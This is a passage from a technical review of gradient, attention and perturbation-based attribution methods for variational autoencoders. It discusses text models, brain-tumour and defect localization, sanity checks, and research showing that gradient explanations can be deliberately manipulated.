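In some encoders, each latent variable has attention weights over the input tokens, which offer another way to see which words shape z. As described earlier, *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice* describes a variable that attended to positions 5 and 6 almost regardless of the words there. In *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, Felhi (2023) tested whether attention in a later version of the model depends on more than position.

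For each latent variable, Felhi counted how often its largest attention weight fell on a word in each of four grammatical roles: verb, subject, direct object and prepositional object. A role's score is the gap between the two variables with the highest rates for that role, and the four scores sum to at most 4. The baseline for comparison was to guess each role's usual position.

On short image captions, the model's average scores ranged from 1.34 to 1.75 depending on the settings, compared with 0.98 for the baseline. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, where word order varies more, they ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, compared with 0.33. This suggests that the attention follows grammatical roles to some extent, but that word position accounts for much of the result on captions. One of the caption averages, 1.43, has a standard deviation of 0.79 over five training runs, so at least one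 run must have scored close to the baseline or below it.

Attention and input gradients address the same question, and in a simple case we can work out how they are related. Suppose that a latent mean is a weighted sum over the tokens, μ = Σ_t a_t v_t. Here v_t is the value that token t contributes, and a softmax computes the attention weights a_t from scores s_t. If v_t and s_t depend only on token t's embedding, the gradient is

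∂μ/∂e_t = a_t [∂v_t/∂e_t + (v_t − μ) ∂s_t/∂e_t].

A token with very little attention usually has a small gradient, because the attention weight a_t multiplies the whole expression. But a token with a lot of attention can have a small gradient too. If one token gets nearly all the attention, then μ ≈ v_t and the second part of the bracket nearly disappears, so the gradient depends on how much v_t changes with the word. If v_t is almost the same for every word, the gradient is close to 0 even though the attention weight is close to 1.

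The variable that attended to positions 5 and 6 could be like this, or it could encode whichever words appear there. Attention weights alone can't distinguish the two cases, but gradients or word replacements could. The simple formula does not hold exactly in Felhi's models because they have several layers. After the first layer, the vector at position 5 already contains information from other words, so attention to that position may bring in information from the second word of the sentence. Felhi also averaged the weights over all layers, and these averages don't show any single route from a word to z.

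### Changing one latent variable

Changing a latent variable and reading the new text shows what the decoder does with that variable. *Disentangling semantics* did this for 100 sentences generated by a model with 48 latent variables on three levels. Resampling each variable ten times per sentence gave 48,000 pairs of original and altered sentences, and a parser identified which parts of each sentence had changed.

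Four variables stood out. One mostly affected the verb, one the subject, one the direct object and one the prepositional object. For example, resampling the direct-object variable changed "a girl is holding a ball" to "a girl is holding a baby". The verb variable was less selective, and changing it often changed the object too.

Felhi found the same side effect in the later model, where resampling the verb variable changed a sentence about a couple sitting on a couch into one about a couple running on a grassy field. This happens because the latent variables are sampled independently, but the decoder has to produce a sensible sentence. People can't easily run on a couch, so the decoder changes the object to fit the new verb. The change in the object therefore doesn't show that the verb variable encodes it. This resembles the objection to masking, except that the unusual combination is in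 z instead of the text.

Swapping is similar, except that the new value comes from another sentence. When Felhi swapped the subject variable between "a woman is talking on a train" and "people are sitting on the beach", the subjects changed places and the rest of each sentence stayed the same. Other swaps were less selective. Exchanging the object variables of two sentences, for example, also changed both subjects and both verbs.

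Neither resampling nor swapping involves the input words, so a conflict with input gradients would not show that any of these methods is wrong. Encoder and decoder readings can still agree. In one of Felhi's models with four latent variables, attention in the encoder and resampling in the decoder both linked the verb and the subject to separate variables, and neither separated the two kinds of object. The match between variables and these roles was looser in the decoder, as expected if the decoder adjusts other words to fit.

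One experiment can test both which latent variables a word affects and whether those variables affect the output. A researcher replaces a word in the input, finds the latent variables that change most, and copies only their new values into the original z. If the decoder then produces the new word, those variables carry the word's influence from input to output.

### Predicting the words from z

Xu and Durrett (2018), in *Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders*, investigated what z contains by training a small network to predict the average of a sentence's word embeddings from the encoder's mean μ. This average reflects which words the sentence uses but not their order. In their main model, the predicted and true averages had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Predicting μ from the average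 embedding was harder, with a similarity of 0.57. They concluded that μ contains more than a list of words.

The two similarities are hard to compare because they concern different spaces, and one space may be easier to predict. Similarity can also be a misleading measure of how much information z carries. When the decoder also received the average embedding directly, a Gaussian version of the model had a KL term of at most 0.4 nats, so z carried almost no information. The prediction from μ still reached a similarity of 0.32, higher than the main model's 0.23. Either a constant guess does that well, or the network picked up tiny differences in μ that sampling noise would hide from the decoder.

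Recovering words and measuring gradients are different tasks. If the encoder uses "San" but not "Francisco", a prediction network could recover both words from z, but only "San" would have a large gradient. The earlier example of a latent variable that records only sentence length is the opposite case.

Xu and Durrett also ran a test that does address the same question as an input gradient. They swapped neighbouring words in a sentence with increasing probability and measured the cosine similarity between the old and new μ. μ changed faster in their main model than in the Gaussian version, which suggests that the main model's μ encodes more about word order. They note that the Gaussian version used z very little, so this comparison provides little evidence about Gaussian latent variables that carry more information.

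### A model in which every gradient score is zero

Xu and Durrett's main model is also a counterexample to gradient scores, though they do not present it as one. It replaces the Gaussian with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is defined on the surface of a sphere. The encoder outputs a unit vector μ, and a constant κ, chosen before training, sets how tightly z clusters around μ. Because the prior is uniform over the sphere, the KL term depends on κ but not on μ, so it is the same for every text.

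This prevents posterior collapse. On the Penn Treebank, with a decoder that receives no preceding words, the model had a KL term of 18.6 nats and a perplexity of 262, compared with 6.3 nats and 379 for the Gaussian version. But the KL-gradient score of every word is zero, because the KL term never changes. Input saliency is also zero, because z always has length 1. Label-free importance with plain gradients is zero too, because the inner product of μ with itself is 1, the maximum for two vectors of length 1, and the slope at a maximum is zero.

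The posterior shift still works. For two von Mises-Fisher distributions with the same κ, it equals

c × (1 − cosine similarity of the old and new μ),

where c depends only on κ and the number of dimensions. When Xu and Durrett measured cosine similarity after swapping words, they were therefore measuring the posterior shift up to a constant. Integrated gradients works too. With the label-free scalar, its scores add up to 1 minus the cosine similarity between μ for the text and μ for the reference. Multiplied by c, they divide the posterior shift between the two texts exactly among the tokens.

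A milder version of the problem may affect Gaussian models trained with "free bits", a common remedy for posterior collapse. This method replaces the KL term in training with max(KL, λ), so the encoder is penalized only when the KL term exceeds a target λ. If the KL term ends up near λ for each text, and not just on average, it will hardly vary, and words will have low KL-gradient scores whatever their effect on z. If the scores are computed from max(KL, λ) instead of the KL term itself, they will be exactly zero for every text whose KL term is below λ.

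### What the decoder gains from z

Decoder gradients measure how z affects the probability of each word. In *Inference & Introspection in Deep Generative Models of Sparse Data*, Krishnan and Hoffman computed the Jacobian of a document model's decoder, which contains the derivative of every word's log-probability with respect to every latent dimension. They averaged it over 400 samples of z from the prior. Each word has a row in the Jacobian, and words with similar rows respond to z in similar ways. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of "zen" included "dharma" and "meditation", and those of "intelligence" included "espionage" and "secrecy".

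They also examined the Jacobian's singular values, which show how many independent directions in the latent space affect the words. Refining the posterior with 100 optimisation steps per document during training led deeper models to use many more directions. The singular values are a useful check for dead dimensions, but averaging the derivatives can hide some effects. If a word's log-probability depends on a latent dimension only through its square, the derivative is positive on one side of zero and negative on the other, and the average is zero.

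These derivatives closely resemble Kim and colleagues' output saliency, but output saliency samples z from a particular text's posterior and takes the norm before averaging. Unlike input gradients, the derivatives leave out the encoder and describe the model as a whole, so "dharma" and "zen" can be neighbours even if the encoder barely responds to "dharma" in a given text.

In *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, Bosc and Vincent (2020) measured how much z helps the decoder, without using gradients. They compared the reconstruction loss at each word position with the loss of an ordinary language model of the same size. A collapsed variational autoencoder behaves like that language model, so a lower loss at a position reflects information from z. On Yahoo texts of 15 words, the improvements were concentrated on the first couple of words and near the end. With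 a KL target of 8, the loss there was about 50% lower. Three other collections, of news, product reviews and Yelp reviews, showed similar peaks in improvement.

To find out whether z stored the words themselves, Bosc and Vincent compared the models with idealised ones whose latent variable was exactly the topic or sentiment label. The ordinary models reproduced a text's first word 2 to 5 times as often. They also reproduced sentence length more often, but by a smaller margin. Bosc and Vincent concluded that these models tend to memorise the first words and the length, and that Kim and colleagues' saliency results had already shown this.

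The Yahoo saliencies left open whether z encodes the type of question or just its first word. The two are hard to separate for questions, because the first word often determines the type, and an idealised model given only the topic could not predict it. But news reports and reviews rarely start with "how" or "why", and their first words benefited from z too. So memorisation of the opening is the better general explanation, though Bosc and Vincent did not test Kim and colleagues' model, and some of its latent dimensions may still encode question type.

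A lower loss at a position doesn't prove that z stores the word at that position, since words depend on one another. Bosc and Vincent argue that this inference is still roughly right, because the decoder works from left to right and distant words are only weakly related. Their measure also concerns the decoder, so it is independent of the input gradients in Kim and colleagues' study. Agreement between the two on the first words makes it less likely that the position effect is an artefact of using the norm of z.

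Bosc and Vincent then changed the architecture to discourage memorisation. One variant's encoder ignores word order and takes the maximum of each embedding coordinate over all the words. Another's decoder uses the same distribution, computed from z, to predict the word at every position. These and a variant with a pretrained encoder recovered the first word and the length less accurately, and their latent variables predicted topic and sentiment better.

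Gradients and masking can disagree sharply for the encoder that takes maxima. Suppose the largest value of some coordinate is 0.90, from "goal", and the next largest is 0.85, from "match". The gradient through that coordinate goes entirely to "goal". But removing "goal" lowers the coordinate only to 0.85, and removing both words could lower it much further. The gradient is correct for a small change to the embedding of "goal", but it greatly overstates the effect of removing the word.

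## Tests where the right answer is known

Masking tests compare a gradient map with the behaviour of the encoder it came from. Other tests compare the map with independently established facts, such as a specialist's outline of a tumour or the settings that produced a computer-drawn shape. Most of these tests use images. In the tests closest to the KL-gradient score, two research groups checked whether it can locate brain tumours and got opposite results.

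### Finding tumours with the KL gradient

Zimmerer and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on brain scans of 1,000 healthy young adults. They then applied it to BraTS2017, a collection of scans from people with brain tumours, with the tumour pixels labelled. The training scans contained no tumours, so a tumour should move the posterior away from the prior, and the pixels with the largest KL gradients should lie inside the tumour.

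Zimmerer, Petersen and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this in *A Case for the Score* (2019), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, first presented in 2018. The gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image points towards more probable images. For a scan with a tumour, it should point towards a healthy brain, with the largest derivatives at the abnormal pixels. They used the training objective as a stand-in for log p(x), and differentiated the whole objective and each of its two terms. They note that the reasoning may fail for images far from the training data, which is where scans with tumours are likely to be.

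The measure of success was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour pixel gets a higher value than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The KL gradient reached 0.939, the gradient of the reconstruction term 0.894, and the reconstruction error, the usual method, 0.817. The gradient of the whole objective also reached 0.939, so adding the reconstruction term to the KL term brought no improvement.

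In the later paper, Zimmerer and colleagues tested how much this depends on the model's settings. They varied the number of latent dimensions, the decoder's assumed noise and the image size, and trained five models for each setting. The KL gradient and its product with the reconstruction error did best in most settings, and the top results were above 0.9. The pattern was similar on scans of stroke patients.

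AUROC depends only on how the pixels rank. Outlining a tumour requires choosing a threshold and marking every pixel above it. The Dice score measures how well the marked area matches the true one. It is twice the number of pixels the two areas share, divided by the sum of their sizes, so it runs from 0 to 1.

A map can have a high AUROC and a low Dice score because tumours are small. Suppose that 100 of the 4,096 pixels in a scan slice belong to a tumour. A threshold that marks 80 of them and 5% of the healthy pixels (about 200) gives a Dice score of 160/380, or about 0.42. The map's AUROC could still be 0.96. A stricter threshold on the same map might mark 56 tumour pixels and 40 healthy ones, which would raise the Dice score to about 0.57 and leave the AUROC unchanged.

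The tumour maps did less well on Dice, scoring 0.36 with default settings and 0.44 after tuning. An earlier method based on reconstruction error scored 0.42, but on a different edition of BraTS, so the tuned maps' lead of 0.02 means little. Two hand-designed methods that use knowledge of brain tumours scored 0.72 and 0.75. Zimmerer and colleagues also set the threshold using annotations from a fifth of the test scans, so even the default result needed some labels.

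Other published Dice scores are just as hard to compare. The review *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) lists scores from 0.30 to 0.65 for variational autoencoders on various editions of BraTS. Some studies set their thresholds on a validation set, and others used a fixed value or a property of the histogram.

### A replication with the opposite result

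Zhou, Deng and Wu (2020), in *Unsupervised anomaly localization using VAE and beta-VAE*, copied the network architecture of the later paper. They trained it on scans of 1,113 people from the same healthy population and tested it on 285 cases from BraTS2018, because they could not obtain the 2017 edition. Their AUROCs were:

| Latent dimensions | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction gradient | KL gradient | KL gradient × reconstruction error |
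|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.860 | 0.901 | 0.853 | 0.831 |
| 64 | 0.856 | 0.900 | 0.809 | 0.800 |
| 256 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.853 | 0.803 |

The reconstruction gradient did best at all three sizes. The product, which was one of the best methods for Zimmerer and colleagues, did worst. At 256 dimensions, their default, the KL gradient trailed the reconstruction gradient by only 0.018, but at 64 by 0.091.

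Zhou and colleagues also combined the methods by fitting a logistic regression on the reconstruction error and the two gradients, using a tenth of the test data. The combination reached 0.903, slightly below the 0.905 of the reconstruction gradient alone, so the KL gradient added nothing in their model. Changing the weight of the KL term in training from 0.1 to 10 hardly affected the KL gradient, whose AUROC stayed between 0.803 and 0.810. However, these models apparently had 64 latent dimensions, the size at which the KL gradient did worst, so the weight might matter more at other sizes.

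Smoothing is one possible cause of the conflict. In *A Case for the Score*, Zimmerer and colleagues averaged the gradients over noisy copies of each image and then blurred the map. Zhou and colleagues describe neither step. Blurring helps because a tumour is a connected patch, while the noise in a gradient map varies from pixel to pixel. If the noise in each pixel were independent, averaging over three-by-three squares would reduce it to a third. That could raise an AUROC from 0.76 to 0.98 for pixels away from the tumour's edge.

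Real noise is not independent, and blurring the reconstruction error raised its AUROC only from 0.817 to 0.843. Gradient maps are noisier, so they may gain more from blurring. But smoothing may not be the whole explanation, because the later paper by Zimmerer and colleagues describes no smoothing and its results still favour the KL gradient.

The groups also trained for different lengths of time. Zimmerer and colleagues stopped after 60 epochs (passes through the training data) in the first paper and when the validation loss stopped falling in the second, while Zhou and colleagues trained for 500 epochs. Long training can fit an encoder closely to its training scans and make its gradients erratic on other scans. Chance may also have played a part. Zhou and colleagues report one number per setting, without a range over repeated runs, and the KL gradient gets worse at 64 dimensions and recovers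 at 256 for no obvious reason.

The gradient of the whole objective, which is the sum of the KL and reconstruction gradients, is another clue. In *A Case for the Score*, its AUROC matched that of the KL gradient. In the replication, it matched that of the reconstruction gradient to within 0.001 at every size. The simplest explanation is that the KL gradient was the larger part of the sum in the first model and the smaller part in the second. If so, the two groups studied models in quite different states, and both results could be right. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the KL gradient's robustness depends entirely on the model's settings and the dataset.

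### How the metric changes the ranking

Both groups ranked the gradients by AUROC, and another metric might have reversed the order. Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020), in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, compared 17 methods on four datasets, three of people with multiple sclerosis (MS) and one of people with glioblastoma, a brain tumour. One method uses the gradient of the whole training objective. Another uses the reconstruction error of the same network, so the two can be compared directly:

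| Dataset | AUROC, gradient | AUROC, error | AUPRC, gradient | AUPRC, error | Best Dice, gradient | Best Dice, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS, main dataset | 0.963 | 0.937 | 0.294 | 0.416 | 0.385 | 0.492 |
| MS, MSLUB | 0.889 | 0.805 | 0.154 | 0.226 | 0.265 | 0.316 |
| MS, MSSEG2015 | 0.923 | 0.896 | 0.081 | 0.216 | 0.173 | 0.336 |
| Glioblastoma | 0.799 | 0.775 | 0.172 | 0.215 | 0.315 | 0.375 |

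AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of marked pixels that are lesions and recall is the share of lesion pixels that are marked. On every dataset, the gradient scores higher than the reconstruction error on AUROC but lower on the other two metrics. On the main MS dataset, the gradient ranks first of all 17 methods on AUROC but eleventh on AUPRC.

Baur and colleagues warn that AUROC overstates performance when lesions are rare, because healthy pixels dominate it. A gradient map can rank nearly all lesion pixels above nearly all healthy ones and still give its highest values to some healthy pixels. Those pixels may outnumber the lesion pixels even if they are a tiny fraction of the healthy tissue. The study does not test the KL gradient separately, so it cannot settle the conflict over tumours, but it does show that a method can score higher on AUROC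 without producing better outlines.

The way results are averaged can change which method scores higher. *MIRTO* (2026), an evaluation protocol for brain scans, compares trained models with the plain brightness of a FLAIR scan, a type of MRI on which many lesions look bright. The AUROC for brightness was 0.018 higher than for a model called REFLECT when the protocol averaged over people, but 0.071 lower when it pooled everyone's pixels. This is probably because the protocol rescaled brightness separately for each person, so the values rank pixels well within one brain but are not comparable between brains. KL gradients could have the same problem, because they grow as a scan's posterior gets further from the prior.

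Brightness would also be a useful control for the tumour tests. Tumours tend to look bright on the T2 scans that Zhou and colleagues used, so a gradient that only followed brightness would find many of them. In *MIRTO*, the brightness of T2 scans scored 0.28 to 0.46 lower on Dice than the models based on reconstruction error, so brightness alone does not produce good outlines, though it might still produce a respectable AUROC.

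Recent large comparisons have mostly tested other methods. For example, *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) trained six models, all based on reconstruction or learned image features, on nearly 6,000 scans of healthy people.

### Defects in manufactured objects

The KL gradient did much worse on photographs of products. *Iterative Energy-Based Projection on a Normal Data Manifold for Anomaly Localization* (Dehaene, Frigo and colleagues, 2020) tested it on MVTec-AD, which has 15 categories of objects and textures with annotated defects. The gradient's AUROC ranged from 0.41 for screws to 0.80 for transistors, with a mean of about 0.60. Reconstruction error averaged 0.78, and multiplying it by the KL gradient gave the same average. For screws, hazelnuts and pills, the KL gradient did worse than guessing, so defective pixels tended to have smaller gradients than normal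 ones.

Dehaene and colleagues argue that one has to follow the gradient all the way to a normal image, rather than compute it only once at the original image. Their method changes the defective image in small steps to reduce its reconstruction error, with a penalty that keeps most pixels as they were. The difference between the first and last images marks the defect. The method raised the mean AUROC to 0.89. Part of the gain comes from a better way of comparing two images, which reaches 0.83 even with an ordinary reconstruction. On brain scans, Zhou and colleagues found that the same method raised the AUROC of reconstruction error only from 0.856 to 0.861.

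### Why finding anomalies is a partial test

An annotation marks where a defect is, but the encoder may respond to something else. The model of Dehaene and colleagues compressed each image to 100 numbers, which a small scratch may hardly affect. An accurate KL gradient would then be small at the scratch, and the test would count this as an error. Conversely, an encoder that responds to every bright pixel will highlight a bright tumour, and the test would count this as a success, although the encoder has no way of representing tumours as such.

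Anomaly detection also suits the KL term especially well, because the KL gradient measures what makes a posterior unusual. Most of what z encodes about a brain scan is ordinary, such as the size of the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain). If a latent mean records ventricle size and is zero for a person with average ventricles, the ventricles may be missing from that person's map, just as token B scored zero in the earlier example. A tumour test cannot detect this omission because nobody has labelled the ventricles as a right answer.

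### Maps for single latent variables

If a latent variable represents one property of the image, its gradient map might show which property. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, made these maps by backpropagating from one latent variable at a time to the encoder's last convolutional layer, whose units form a set of coarse images called feature maps. They weighted each feature map by the latent variable's average derivative with respect to the units in that map, then added up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero. They call the result an attention map, although it involves no attention layer.

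They tested the maps on MVTec-AD by differentiating the sum of all the latent means, rather than one latent variable at a time. The AUROC was 0.98 for hazelnuts and 0.97 for screws, but only 0.74 for capsules. The KL gradient of Dehaene and colleagues did worse than guessing on hazelnuts and screws. The overlap with the true defects was poorer. For screws, the intersection over union (the area that both outlines share divided by the area that either covers) was 0.17 at the best threshold, equivalent to a Dice score of about 0.29.

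The sum of the means is an odd choice of scalar. In a model with a standard Gaussian prior, reversing the sign of one latent variable, and reversing it again before the decoder, gives an equivalent model. But the sum changes from μ₁ + μ₂ to μ₁ − μ₂, and the map changes with it. The KL term and the label-free scalar stay the same.

The results were also hard to reproduce. *Paper Replication*, a report for a 2020 reproducibility challenge, obtained similar maps for handwritten digits but could not confirm the claimed state-of-the-art results on MVTec-AD. On videos of pedestrians, the maps did worse than the replicators' own baseline, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.92, against 0.86 for reconstruction error. The published code covered only the digits, so the replicators wrote the rest themselves, and some of the differences may come from details missing from the original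 paper.

A dataset called dSprites allows a more direct test of single latent variables. It contains 737,280 simple drawings, and a program set the shape, size, orientation and position in each. In a disentangled model, each latent variable responds to one of these factors and ignores the others. Liu and colleagues tried to encourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective of FactorVAE, an existing disentangling model. For the maps A¹ and A² of two latent variables, the penalty is

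2 × Σ min(A¹, A²) / Σ (A¹ + A²),

where the sums run over pixels. This is a version of the Dice score for maps with continuous values, so training pushes the two maps apart.

A standard test of disentanglement holds one factor constant, varies the others, and checks whether the latent variable that changes least identifies the constant factor. The best score with the penalty was about 0.90, compared with 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE, a model that multiplies the KL term by a constant β. *Paper Replication* found a smaller improvement. The experiment suggests that separating the maps during training improves disentanglement, but it does not test whether anyone could name the factor by looking at a map.

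Crabbé and van der Schaar found that maps of individual latent variables were hard to interpret. They trained 120 disentangled variational autoencoders on MNIST digits and 120 on dSprites, with β set to 1, 5 or 10. For each latent mean, they made a map with Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over randomly chosen reference images. They measured the correlation between the maps of each pair of latent variables. If stronger disentanglement makes latent variables respond to different parts of the image, the correlation should fall as β rises.

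As β increased, the similarity of the maps fell only slightly on MNIST (Spearman correlation −0.15) and rose on dSprites (+0.43). Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined the model with the least similar maps on each dataset. Even in these models, a latent variable could respond to the inside of a square in one drawing and only to its edges in a similar one.

They explain the dSprites result by pointing out that different factors can depend on the same pixels. A shape's position and size, for instance, can both be read from its edges. In a row of pixels with a single white bar, adding a white pixel to either end makes the bar one pixel wider and moves its centre half a pixel toward that end.

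| Latent variable | Effect of a pixel at the left end | Effect of a pixel at the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the bar | −½ | +½ |
| Width of the bar | +1 | +1 |

The two latent variables, position and width, are perfectly disentangled. But if the maps show only the size of each effect, both highlight the two ends equally and their correlation is 1. With the signs included, the correlation is 0. A map without signs shows where a latent variable gets its information but not how it combines that information, and position and width differ only in how they combine it.

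However, Crabbé and van der Schaar assumed that disentanglement increases with β rather than measuring it directly. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the best β-VAE had β = 4, so a model with β = 10 may be no more disentangled than one with β = 5. The explanation about edges does not depend on this assumption. Since dSprites records every factor, a researcher can also change only the size of a shape and see which latent variables change, without using the maps.

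### Planting a signal in text

In text, researchers can plant the right answer themselves. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* does this for classifiers by adding artificial tokens to copies of real texts and setting the label according to the token. For example, one token always means a positive review. Classifiers trained with these copies learned the rule and were at least 99.7% accurate on texts with a planted shortcut. Classifiers trained only on the original texts were 50% accurate, which is chance. The planted tokens must therefore be the most important ones in these texts, and a good attribution method should rank them first.

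On BERT, a transformer, 87% to 100% of the tokens ranked highest by the L2 norm of the gradient were the planted ones, across nine combinations of dataset and rule. On an LSTM, the norm found a single planted token at least 95% of the time in two datasets but only 37% of the time in the third. When the rule involved two tokens, it found only about half of them. Gradient times input was better on the LSTM in most cases and much worse on BERT. The norm's poor results on the LSTM matter here because Kim and colleagues' text encoder is also an LSTM. However, each result comes from a single training run, and explaining a class score is a different task from explaining a latent variable.

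A similar test for a text latent variable needs more care, because no label forces the model to encode the planted token. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the encoder's input contains token P or token Q, at a random position. The decoder's target leaves out this token but includes a marker word that depends on it. Encoding the coin toss in z would lower the reconstruction loss on the marker by log 2, or about 0.69 nats, but it would raise the average KL term by at least as much, so the total loss would not fall.

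Repeating the marker five times solves this if the decoder predicts each word independently given z. Encoding the marker in z then reduces the reconstruction loss by up to 3.5 nats, while the minimum increase in the KL term stays the same. A decoder that conditions on the preceding words could predict the other four markers from the first, so the repetition would not help.

The test could then run as follows:

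1. Train the model and check that a simple classifier can recover the coin toss from z. Swapping P for Q in the encoder's input should also change the markers in the output.
2. Plant a third token, R, equally often and at random positions, with no effect on the target.
3. Compute the KL-gradient score and its alternatives for every token.
4. Compare how highly each method ranks P and Q with how highly it ranks R.

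The comparison with R is necessary because ordinary words in a text also shape z, so a planted token might not rank first. R shows how high a token ranks just because it is artificial. Neither Serban et al. nor Kim et al. ran this kind of test on their text models.

The test could also expose the failure of integrated gradients in the earlier example, where a mean moves from 1 to −1. Integrated gradients of the KL term give P a score of zero if the encoder represents P and Q by opposite means with the same variance, Q is the reference for P, and the other tokens stay the same. The plain KL gradient could still detect P.

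## Known failures of input gradients

A planted token tests a score in one model. Researchers have also scrambled networks' weights, shifted their inputs, deliberately altered their gradients and proved theorems to find general ways in which gradient attributions mislead. Almost all of this work concerns classifiers, so the implications given below for encoders and the KL term are derived from the definitions, not from experiments.

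### Scrambled weights and labels

An attribution map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced all of a trained classifier's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although such a network does no better than chance on new images.

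Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. On Inception v3, a photograph classifier, integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the signed maps from the trained and randomized networks dropped to zero almost at once. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the bird.

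A network with random weights can produce a plausible map even without that multiplication. In a network with a single 3×3 filter, analysed by Adebayo and colleagues, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. That pattern changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even if the network is untrained.

Later papers dispute how much the tests prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so the saliency maps of a trained network and a random one may both be correct to highlight it. They trained one network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and others to classify images with several objects. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the weight test, as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the test is too weak to separate good methods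 from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that good methods can also do badly in the weight-randomisation test. On photographs, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients in this test but much better at finding regions whose blurring changed the prediction. Noisy methods get excellent results in the test because two unrelated noisy maps have almost no similarity. Good methods can do badly because randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so their maps may change little. If the activations in one group of units are at least ten times those in another group of the same size, the weaker group will contribute more under random weights at most about 3% of the time. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for detecting whether randomisation has an effect,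 not for ranking methods.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps by rank correlation and leaves out the similarity index that Binder and colleagues criticised. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), after full randomisation, one type of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the overlap between their top tenths of image patches was only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the weight test to a weather forecasting model rather than a classifier. The maps changed increasingly as randomisation moved down from the output, and all had collapsed completely once it reached the encoder and the input layer.

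In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the weight test on a BERT model trained to classify film reviews. The new token scores from integrated gradients had a median cosine similarity near zero with the originals, even though the method multiplies by the input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to summing signed values over the embedding coordinates, which cancels most of the effect of multiplying by the input.

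That explanation does not apply to the KL-gradient score, because its terms are squared and cannot cancel. The score is also never negative, which makes cosine similarity misleading, so comparing ranks is safer. If two unrelated lists of scores each have a standard deviation half their mean, their cosine similarity is still about 0.8.

An encoder that starts by summing word embeddings will always fail the weight test, because its KL-gradient scores rank words by frequency with or without training. For a recurrent encoder, the result depends on which layers are randomised. If only the layer that computes μ and σ from the final state h is randomised, a token that hardly affects h will still have a low score, so the scores before and after randomisation will inevitably be somewhat similar. A fair test also has to randomise the recurrent weights and the embeddings.

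A variational autoencoder has no labels to shuffle, but one could pair texts at random, keep the pairs fixed, and train the decoder to produce one text when the encoder is given the other. Identifying one of 10,000 texts takes about 9.2 nats. Kim and colleagues' model needed 327.5 nats for an average text, so memorising the pairs would reduce the reconstruction loss by more than it added to the KL penalty. If the word rankings stayed the same in such a model, they could not depend on any natural relation between a word and the information z must carry.

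### Shifted inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) shifted a network's inputs without changing its weights. They trained a digit classifier on pixel values between 0 and 1, then built a second network for values between −1 and 0. The second network differs only in its first-layer biases, which change from b to b − w·m to cancel the shift, where w is the weights and m is the shift. Both networks make identical predictions, with 98.3% accuracy, so their saliency maps should be identical too.

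Plain gradients passed, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference failed. Integrated gradients passed when the reference was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value moves with the shift. With that same reference, it failed when the shift was a chequered pattern instead of the same number for every pixel.

Adding a vector m to every token embedding also leaves the plain gradient of the KL term unchanged if the encoder's first layer absorbs the shift, because the KL term is then the same function with its origin moved. Gradient times input does change, and for text the problem is severe. The shift adds g_t·m to the value for token t, where g_t is the token's gradient. An 80-token text with 512-dimensional embeddings can have 80 linearly independent gradients, in which case a suitable m can give the tokens any set of values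 without changing any posterior. Integrated gradients avoids the problem if its reference is the embedding of an actual token, which shifts along with the others.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* uses a constant function to prove that every complete method needs a reference. If the output is always a nonzero constant c, a method that assigns zero to inputs without effect must assign zero to every input, so the attributions cannot add up to c. The von Mises-Fisher model of Xu and Durrett is an example, because its KL term is the same for every text and no word accounts for any of it.

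### Gradients altered on purpose

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, made the gradients of text classifiers misleading while hardly changing their predictions. They trained a small second network, the facade, to have large gradients at chosen tokens while giving every class the same probability, then added its outputs to those of a normal classifier. The facade adds roughly the same amount to every class, so the original classifier still determines the prediction, but the facade dominates the gradient. The merged BERT model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of film reviews and 98% of sentence pairs in a test of logical inference.

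In one version, the facade targeted stop words, such as "the" and "of". The table shows how often the highest-scoring token was a stop word. The gradient method here is the absolute value of gradient times input.

| Task and network | Gradient, original | Gradient, merged | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 13.9% | 97.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
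| Inference, BERT | 5.1% | 79.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Question answering, BERT | 12.1% | 40.8% | 7.9% | 13.6% |
| Sentiment, LSTM | 0.9% | 71.2% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

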